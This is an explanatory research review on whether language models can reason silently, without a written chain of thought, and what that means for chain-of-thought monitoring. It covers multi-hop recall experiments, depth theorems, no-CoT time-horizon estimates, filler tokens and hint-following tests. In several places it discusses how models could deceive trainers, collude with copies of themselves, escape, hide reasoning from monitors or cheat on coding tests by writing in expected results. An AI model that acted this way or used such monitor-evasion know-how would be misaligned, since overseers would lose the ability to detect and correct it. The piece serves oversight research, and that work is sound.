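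Yao and colleagues attributed the large amount of training data needed to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to need written steps, because ordinary text can't cover every combination of relations. But models could still become good at the combinations that are common in text. An average over random trivia would underestimate this ability, as it would have for the chains through countries in SOCRATES.

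When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop, it needed only 100,000 four-hop examples instead of two million. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less. The ordered training seems to work because the circuit for each hop can build on the one before. The model still needed more data for each additional hop, as did larger models of up to 774 million parameters.

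Longer chains also needed more layers. Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks on the smaller set of facts, using enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Accuracy passed 90 percent with three layers on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five layers on four-hop questions, so each extra hop required about one more layer. Interventions on a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions showed why: changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third, and so on. This small network worked through the chain in order, whereas Liu and colleagues found a jumbled order in Llama 3 8B.

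The researchers also proved that the number of layers $L$ must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of hops $k$:

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits in each activation, $d$ is the length of the vector at each position, and $H$ is the number of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. In a question such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name. Information about the relations can reach the last few positions only through attention, which carries a limited number of bits per layer. The number of different chains grows exponentially with $k$, so a long enough chain needs more bits than a given number of layers can carry.

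The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on whom the question is about. The bound is also extremely loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with $d = 768$, $H = 12$ and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only when the chain exceeds 1.2 million hops. The finding of roughly one layer per hop therefore rests on the experiments, not the theorem. It also doesn't transfer directly to large models. At that rate, a model with dozens of layers would manage dozens of hops, but the models Greenblatt tested in late 2025 were at or near chance on four, so depth alone evidently wasn't what limited them.

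### Serial steps in a 100-layer model

Depth limits how many computations a model can do one after another. If a model has 100 layers, each counted as one serial step, and it answers immediately, any chain of computations from the question to the answer has at most 100 steps. A longer prompt or filler tokens don't raise this limit, because every path through the added positions still passes through the same 100 layers.

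If the model writes before answering, the count starts again with each written token. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens, the longest possible chain is

$$D = L \times (T + 1)$$

With no written tokens ($T = 0$), the longest chain, $D$, is 100. With 1,000 written tokens, it is $100 \times 1{,}001 = 100{,}100$, about a thousand times longer. A looped transformer also raises the limit, but without writing any tokens.

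A written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. Any chain longer than 100 steps has to pass through at least one such token, which is the mathematical basis for expecting hard problems to leave some trace in the text. However, 100 steps may be plenty for a dangerous thought, and the formula gives only the maximum. Most written tokens continue a sentence and don't carry a new result.

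### What theorems say about writing

Complexity theorists study how a problem's demands grow with the length of its input, $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which problems a transformer can solve if it may write $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. They proved that

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

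The middle term is the set of problems such a transformer can solve. The left side means that it can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. It does this by writing one token for each step of the machine. The right side means that it can't solve any problem that needs more than about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory.

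| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading. Tracking five cups while someone shuffles them is a problem of this kind. P contains all the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

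The second row reflects a later, tighter bound than the one from 2023. A chain of thought this short adds little because there are only polynomially many possible texts of that length, and a circuit can examine all of them at once. At the other end, Li and colleagues showed that $T$ written tokens let a fixed-depth transformer solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, even if the transformer's activations have only a fixed number of bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

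### What theorems say about depth

These results treat the number of layers as fixed while the input grows without limit. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal instead let the number of layers grow slowly, in proportion to $\log n$ for an input of length $n$. Transformers of this depth can recognize any regular language and decide whether a path connects two points in a network, a standard model of multi-step reasoning.

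Their method for the second problem is to double the length of the paths with each round. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that there is a path of at most $2^\ell$ links from $i$ to $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \exists k:\; B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j)$$

The network first finds all one-link paths, then joins pairs of them into two-link paths, then four-link paths, and so on. A path of 1,024 links takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. So a network limited to 100 serial steps can do more than 100 steps of reasoning if it can work on different parts of the chain at the same time.

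With this construction, 32 layers are enough for networks of 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the second limit practically unbounded. That is true of depth, but the construction also needs $n^3$ filler tokens for a network of $n$ points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points. Recognizing regular languages needs no filler, and for that task 80 layers are enough for inputs of hundreds of thousands of symbols.

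They also checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a series of shuffles of five objects and recorded the longest series that each depth could handle with at least 95 percent accuracy. The best models followed the line

$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

so doubling the series required about five more layers. On this line, a 24-layer model can track about 300 shuffles in a row, many more than it has layers. Extra width helped far less, since doubling it added only about seven shuffles.

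This seems to conflict with the finding of about one layer per hop, but the tasks differ. Two shuffles of five objects combine into a single shuffle, whatever order the objects are in, so a network can combine shuffles in the middle of the series before it has processed the earlier ones. To do the same for "the instructor of the teacher of", it would have to work out the combined relation for every possible person, which would take a very large table with thousands of stored entities. Chains of recalled facts are therefore probably among the harder tasks to do without writing out the steps, and a model's success or failure on them is a poor guide to how it would handle problems that are easier to divide.

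### From the proofs to real models

The separations between these classes are conjectured. If TC⁰ contains everything in P, the theorems are still true, but writing out intermediate steps adds no computational power at this level of analysis. The constructions also use idealized transformers. In the 2023 paper, for example, attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

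The limits apply to inputs that grow without bound. A transformer of fixed depth can't track shuffles of every length, but a real one could still track every series that anyone will ever give it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore question how much these bounds restrict frontier models with more than a hundred layers. Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, look hard even for a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. But the theorems don't give the problem size at which a particular model would have to start writing out intermediate steps, and nobody has shown that planning a deception or hiding a flaw in code is that kind of problem.

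A proof that some setting of the parameters solves a problem also doesn't mean that training will find that setting. On the shuffling task, training did find a solution at close to the predicted depth. With facts, Yao and colleagues needed two million examples to teach four hops to a network that had more than enough layers, and Karmim and colleagues couldn't teach two hops for unexposed people. So far, practice has limited silent recall more than depth has, and a developer can change what a model practices by changing its training data.

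The theorems also concern only the number of tokens, not their meaning. They imply that a long enough serial computation has to pass through the text, but the tokens that carry it needn't make sense to a human reader.

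## How much models can do before writing anything

Chains of facts test one narrow skill. People who supervise AI systems also want to know how large a task a model can finish without writing anything down, whether the task is a geometry problem, a line of code or a decision about whether to obey an instruction. Percentage scores on such different tests are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into the time a person would need for the same task.

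### From test scores to minutes

The no-CoT time horizon, the human time at which a model's silent success rate falls to half, adapts a measure that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had already used for models that reason in writing. Researchers estimate how long each question would take a person, record whether the model answers it correctly, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

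$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = a - b\ln t, \qquad t_{50} = e^{a/b}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The horizon, $t_{50}$, is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, and $b$ measures how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of one-minute tasks, 67 percent of two-minute tasks, 33 percent of eight-minute tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-minute tasks. The odds of success are 4, 2, ½ and ¼, so they halve whenever the length doubles. A curve with $a = \ln 4$ and $b = 1$ fits all four results and crosses 50 percent at four minutes, so the model's horizon is four minutes, even though the test contained no four-minute tasks.

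If every human time in this example were twice as long as it should be, the true horizon would be two minutes. But correcting the error would halve every other model's horizon too, so the estimated growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Trends are therefore easier to establish than individual values.

The horizon also becomes unstable when $b$ is small, that is, when success hardly depends on task length. This instability matters a great deal for the newest models. With $b = 1$, a model that raises its odds of success on every task by half also lengthens its horizon by half. With $b = 0.25$, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by about five.

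### Competition mathematics in late 2025

Greenblatt made an early estimate of this kind in December 2025, using mathematics problems. He put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months.

Greenblatt had difficulty finding suitable problems, as he explains in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Without a chain of thought, Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 percent right on well-known American competitions, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was working the problems out should do worse on the hard ones, so Greenblatt concluded that it had memorized many of the answers. He instead assembled 907 less familiar problems, about 600 of them from a middle-school competition and most of the rest from obscure Hungarian contests. On these, the model's accuracy fell smoothly as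 difficulty rose.

One problem near the 50 percent point asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right, but it got the wrong answer to a problem of similar estimated length, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (the answer is eight). In both cases, the prompt repeated the problem five times.

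The human times are the weak point, because no people were timed. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Most adults would need longer, so "3.5 minutes" describes a fast solver. The estimates could also be biased. If a model rates a problem as quick partly because models find it easy, human time will seem to predict the model's success better than it really does. Greenblatt doubts that estimates below half a minute mean much.

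### Forty-three benchmarks and a forecast

*Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and a large group of colleagues including Greenblatt, extended this work well beyond mathematics. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions. The subjects included coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and tasks directly relevant to safety, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. They used special prompts and restricted the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning first.

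They had measured human times for some benchmarks and ran small trials with people for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and used its estimates. As a second measure of difficulty, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, try each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

| | Human time | o3-mini reasoning tokens |
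|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 50 percent horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 373 days (167–691) | 437 days (341–571) |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The two measures give similar growth rates, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from faulty time estimates. Ward and colleagues addressed the weakness in Greenblatt's study most directly by using only questions with measured human times, and the doubling time stayed roughly the same. When they analyzed subjects separately, doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days.

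The horizon itself is much less certain than its growth. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under one minute to 62 minutes. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and a model may need only a single lookup for a fact that takes a person ten minutes to find or work out. Ward and colleagues accept that they aren't measuring reasoning alone, but think enough of the questions require reasoning for the overall figure to track it reasonably well.

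Models have improved about twice as fast when they can write out their reasoning. METR's time horizon for software tasks, which allows a chain of thought, doubled every 182 days. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4 and attribute most of the later progress to written reasoning. This helped monitoring, because a growing share of what models could do depended on text that someone could read.

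Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to make a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt that it is enough to plan how to deceive its trainers or collude with other copies of itself, and expect that 25 minutes would allow much more subversion. They claim only that models could do this much reasoning without writing it down, not that current models hide their reasoning.

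### GPT-6 Astra

The median forecast in *Think Fast* was a no-CoT time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra came out three months after that forecast, and members of the team ran it on 37 of their benchmarks within days. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and almost certainly between 8 minutes and an hour.

At the growth rate in *Think Fast*, going from 3 minutes to 15 should have taken about two years and five months, and reaching 40 minutes should have taken nearly four years. The increase took about five months, counting from April 2026, when the data behind the forecast ended. Even the bottom of the range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

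However, the range depends more on an assumption than on data. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and the suite has few long tasks. A curve fitted to the real results on the 31 short-answer benchmarks has a $b$ of 0.28, so doubling the length of a task lowers Astra's odds of success by 17 percent. The curve reaches 50 percent success at two and a half hours, which is much longer than most of the tasks, and the statistical uncertainty in that estimate has no useful upper limit.

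The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question, in order to get a usable figure. This cut the estimate to 19 minutes. A reader objected that the assumption contradicts the fitted curve and asked what other evidence supported it. The researchers replied that Astra does badly on some fairly short puzzles, so it would presumably fail at much longer ones, and that a silent horizon of 32 hours is implausible to begin with. These are good reasons to expect failure on very long tasks, but they don't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to add.

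| Imaginary benchmarks, from 4 hours upward | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 hours | 10 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| 10 | 24 minutes | 8 minutes to 1.2 hours |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 47 minutes |

Excluding the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied gives a horizon of 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the model's best results. The post's appendix gives a lower figure, a median of two to three minutes across the benchmarks that yielded usable horizons individually. GPT-5.5's three-minute figure, which the appendix recommends as the comparison, pools all the short-answer benchmarks, including those Astra has since mastered. The two figures therefore measure different things, and their similarity doesn't show that there was almost no progress.

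The 80 percent horizon varies much less. For Astra, it is about one minute when estimated from the real data alone, and one and a half minutes with the imaginary benchmarks included. A model can therefore have a silent horizon of half an hour and still often fail at a two-minute task. This limits any plan that needs several silent steps to go right in a row.

Raw accuracy gives the clearest comparison with GPT-5.5, since it requires no assumptions about human time.

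| Benchmark, answers without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from colored grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Predicting test cases for code | 54% | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
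| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. Many of the largest gains came on tasks where each step depends on the one before, and Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. Looping may again be part of the cause, though the small gains on sudoku and KenKen show that not all serial tasks became easy.

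Astra received a new instruction to work in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token, which the researchers say helped bring out its ability. GPT-5.5 had no such instruction, so better prompting may account for part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole rise from 1 to 55 percent.

Mathematics allows a comparison over a longer period. On the suite's competition problems alone, Astra's horizon is 15 minutes by the direct fit and 24 minutes by the median of repeated resampling. *Think Fast* reports that the UK AI Security Institute separately estimated about 30 minutes on mathematics. Greenblatt estimated 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months earlier, and extrapolating his trend gives about 7 minutes for Astra. The estimates for Astra are two to four times that, which is probably too large a gap to be explained by differences in how the human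 times were estimated.

One model doesn't establish a new rate of growth. If a change of architecture caused the increase, it could be a one-time jump, after which the older trend resumes from a higher level. Still, the institute's researchers (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

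Readers of the Astra post disagreed about how dangerous a half-hour horizon is. One argued that four minutes is plenty of time for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that a model on a long assignment could have such thoughts any number of times. Another replied that an hour is still too short to make real long-term plans or evade good monitors, provided that AI companies are moderately competent. The disagreement depends partly on whether a model can carry an unwritten plan from one forward pass to the next, as Claude 3.5 Haiku carried its planned rhyme to the end of a line. The horizon doesn't measure this, because each test question stands alone, whereas an agent runs thousands of forward passes on one assignment. If an agent can carry plans this way, it could reason without writing for much longer than the horizon.

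### Filler tokens and repeated questions

All of these horizons are minimums, and one easy way to exceed them is to lengthen the prompt. In Greenblatt's tests, putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after a mathematics problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect.

With 300 extra positions, the network can do 300 more computations at each layer, and the last position can then collect the results through attention. The number of layers stays the same, so this adds parallel computation but no serial computation.

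One of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems shows what this can and can't achieve:

$$(77 - (-56)) - \left(-65 - \left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{-35 \times 23}{30} \right\rfloor \times (-68)\right)\right)$$

The longest chain has five steps. The product is −805, dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives the answer, 2,034. Extra positions can't shorten this chain, but the model can use them to compute the 133 at the same time and to split the work within a step, as Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. They might also allow several attempts at the same step. Greenblatt's results don't show which of these happens, but they do show that parallel computation helps even on quite serial problems. On a set of such expressions, ten repetitions raised Opus 4.5's score from 47 to 60 percent.

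To track the serial limit, Redwood Research proposes that AI companies disclose their models' opaque serial depth. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined this measure as the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck, such as a written token.

Repetition may have an advantage over filler because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The model first processes the opening of a problem without access to the question that follows, but in a second copy, every token can attend to the whole first copy. This would fit Greenblatt's finding that repetition is generally more reliable than filler, especially for weaker models. Counting to 100 as filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic set from 53 to 32 percent, while ten repetitions of the problem raised it to 68.

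Models from before 2024 gained nothing from either method without special training. The table shows the effect of repetition on the competition problems.

| Model | Problem given once | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
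| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% |

Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the first model to gain measurably from repetition. GPT-5.1 came out much later and gained nothing, so a model's age doesn't fully explain whether it benefits. Greenblatt thinks that models start to benefit at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, and that the gain then stays at around 0.4 doublings, which makes the time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

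The longer prompt might instead have helped by making the model try harder or by suggesting that the right answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this after a reader raised it. Telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow, without supplying any, left its accuracy at 46 percent. Supplying the numbers without explaining them gave 50 percent, and supplying them as "distractor tokens" gave 51. Dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers. The improvement therefore comes from the filler tokens themselves, whatever the prompt says about them.

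Greenblatt describes this as very basic metacognition, because the model has to allocate work to positions whose text doesn't indicate what to compute there. When readers questioned the word, he conceded that he had meant nothing precise by it and that the mechanism might be less interesting. Nobody noticed the ability for more than a year and a half after Claude 3 Opus acquired it, which adds to the risk that a developer's tests underestimate a model.

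Astra gains more from filler than Opus 4.5 did. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, from a baseline of 77 percent, with smaller gains on graduate-level science and a benchmark called "hash". But counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming. The 15-to-40-minute estimate comes from tests without filler.

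### Perplexity and silent ability

Some causes of a model's ability to work without a chain of thought are visible before the model is finished. In a study dated November 10, 2026, OpenAI examined how each stage of development affects this ability and the model's control over what its chain of thought contains, both of which could make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor. Ability without a chain of thought improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the network after pretraining on general text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

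Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces.

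Pretraining gives good reason to expect the link that OpenAI found. A model predicts each token in a single forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps first. Much human text omits the steps between a question and its answer, so a model that predicts such text better must often be doing more of those steps internally. In a smaller-scale example of this effect, Karmim and colleagues' models learned to combine facts internally only from training text that left out the bridge.

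Twelve days after the study, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as a common measure that AI developers could use to compare progress and set shared safety standards. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unpublished material from OpenAI's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexities and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

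In a December 5 post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity in a base model reliably goes with greater no-CoT ability in the finished model. If so, a company that improves its pretraining also makes its models harder to monitor through their chains of thought, whether or not it intends to, and architecture changes can add to the effect. Draganover asks all leading developers to publish how their models' no-CoT horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

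The timing supports the argument. OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Ward and colleagues found that most progress in that period came from written reasoning. Pretraining then began to improve quickly, and Astra's ability without written reasoning far exceeded the forecast. But Astra's architecture is also unusual, so its results can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in their later training, so a correlation across a few models can't establish how much of the gain comes from perplexity itself.

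OpenAI's older models are a counterexample to the strictest version of the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close on the company's perplexity chart, though almost three years separate them. But in Greenblatt's tests without a chain of thought, GPT-5.2 solved 27 percent of the competition problems and GPT-4 solved 17 percent. In arithmetic, the scores were 25 percent and 10.5 percent. Unless the chart is misleading, something other than perplexity must have improved GPT-5.2's ability to do mathematics without a chain of thought.

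It may be, to some extent. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. When the same text is divided into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so a model's perplexity per token can rise even if it understands the text better. Mowshowitz points out that differences in tokenizers and training data also make it hard to compare companies, and that perplexity doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent acceleration is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. Ord has also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would give them an advantage on a test made from a codebase.

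*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) tested two of these objections on 19 open reasoning models. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokenizer and measured perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The choice of text made little difference to the results, which weakens the objection about code. The evidence for the objection about later training was much stronger. Among models with equally good base networks, scores on a general index of capabilities still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

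This limits what a cap on perplexity could achieve, because developers could keep improving their models by other means. Ivanov's study is weaker evidence about silent reasoning, because its models can write at length before they answer. If later training mostly makes models better at using written steps, progress at a fixed perplexity would be easier to monitor than progress from pretraining. That is less reassuring given OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning, which is part of this later training, can also give a model more control over what it writes.

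## What chain-of-thought monitoring catches in controlled tests

Even if a model can do several minutes of human work in silence, monitoring its chain of thought could still catch serious misbehavior that takes more work than that. Korbak and colleagues made this case in July 2025. Their argument has three premises:

1. A transformer can't complete a task with a long enough series of dependent steps unless it writes some of them down.
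2. The most harmful things an AI system could do, such as sabotaging a project or copying itself to outside computers unnoticed, are tasks of this kind.
3. By default, people can understand what a model writes while it reasons.

If all three are true, a model has to plan such acts in text that a monitor can read.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to write from a habit of writing. Models often write down reasoning they could have done silently, and some chains of thought have revealed misbehavior with phrases like "Let's hack". The habit helps a monitor catch misbehavior, but it gives little reason to trust a chain of thought that looks innocent. A model that writes only out of habit might stop if, for example, training rewards shorter reasoning or the model learns that someone is reading. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from need and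 how much from habit.

### Steps that a model has to write

Claude's route from Dallas to Austin doesn't refute this argument, because two hops are a short series. The argument needs only some limit on silent reasoning, and opaque serial depth, the Google DeepMind measure that Redwood Research wants companies to disclose, puts a number on it. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a network down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest series between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, this depth is at most

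$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, that comes to 4,490. For the largest Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, the maximum is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations in the small model, so a longer prompt hardly raises the limit.

These figures are upper bounds on how many arithmetic operations a model can do in sequence, and they can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps. Adding up a thousand numbers takes about ten operations in a row, even if the network adds as many pairs as possible at once. A depth of 11,662 therefore doesn't show whether a model could plan a theft without writing the plan down. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. If a network fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, its depth would grow with the length of its reasoning,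 and it would no longer have to write out a long plan.

Redwood Research published a more specific version of the measure in November 2026 and found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with their number of layers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can probably do much more without a chain of thought largely because it uses its depth better. Models can therefore learn to do far more without a chain of thought even if the limit on their depth stays almost fixed.

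*Ceiling of a Task* (Fan and Xiao, 2026) proves that if filler tokens or a restatement of the question replace a model's written steps on a serial task, accuracy falls to a ceiling that depends on the task. On the most serial tasks, that ceiling is no better than guessing. Fan and Xiao also trained small transformers to compute the combined result of a long series of operations, a task similar to tracking shuffled objects. The models solved problems of every length with written steps, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. There is therefore strong evidence that standard transformers need to write out long serial tasks, but it's much less certain that dangerous plans are long and serial enough to exceed what a model can do without writing.

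### Hints that take work to use

Researchers can test part of the argument without a dangerous model by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its chain of thought. In many experiments, models have followed the hint but given other reasons for their answer. Some people have concluded from this that chains of thought are useless for monitoring.

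METR disagreed with that conclusion. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it asked whether a chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves some things out. METR gave models clues to questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use.

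Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the Gemini experiment on eleven models from six families. They used hard science questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The simple hint stated the wrong answer in a tag near the question, while the complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to find it. They counted how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint at all.

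With the simple hint, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points in two open models to 38 points in GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B still had an excess of 17 points, although it received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the complex hint but almost always disclosed it.

These results support monitoring more clearly than they support the necessity argument. A model might not follow a complex hint because it can't decode the hint without writing out its reasoning, or because having to write out the reasoning makes it less likely to follow a hint it could decode. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, as Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge.

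Another test measured directly whether models need a chain of thought, by comparing how accurately each model decoded five types of hint with and without one. Most of the models needed to write out multi-digit multiplication. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5's accuracy on these hints fell by 44 to 56 points, while Opus 4.8's fell by at most 12. Because models may differ in which tasks they need to write out, developers would have to repeat such tests for each new model.

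Models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the hint without it. For every combination of model and hint type, they followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the models wrote out their reasoning more by default than out of necessity, and nobody had asked them to hide anything. Other studies have found that models can sometimes change their reasoning text so that it reveals less to a monitor.

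### Motives and simple decisions

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave open whether all of them do. A model that people trust with important work could do great damage with one simple action. Even a complicated scheme may start with something simple, such as recognizing a test, preferring one outcome to another, or deciding to cheat. A model might write out the steps of a plan but not its motive, and the steps alone could look like ordinary work.

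Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) make this objection precise in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They point out that a model may need a chain of thought for its task without needing one for what the monitor is meant to detect. They distinguish four levels of need and illustrate them with a model that cheats on a coding task.

| Level | What requires a chain of thought | How the model cheats |
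|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The task is easy, and the model simply writes the expected test results into its code |
| 1 | The task | The model reasons at length about a hard task, then decides to copy in the test results without further reasoning |
| 2 | The task and the cheating, but no step is mainly about cheating | The possibility of cheating influences reasoning that is mostly about the code |
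| 3 | A series of steps mainly about cheating | The cheat is complicated, so the model has to plan it |

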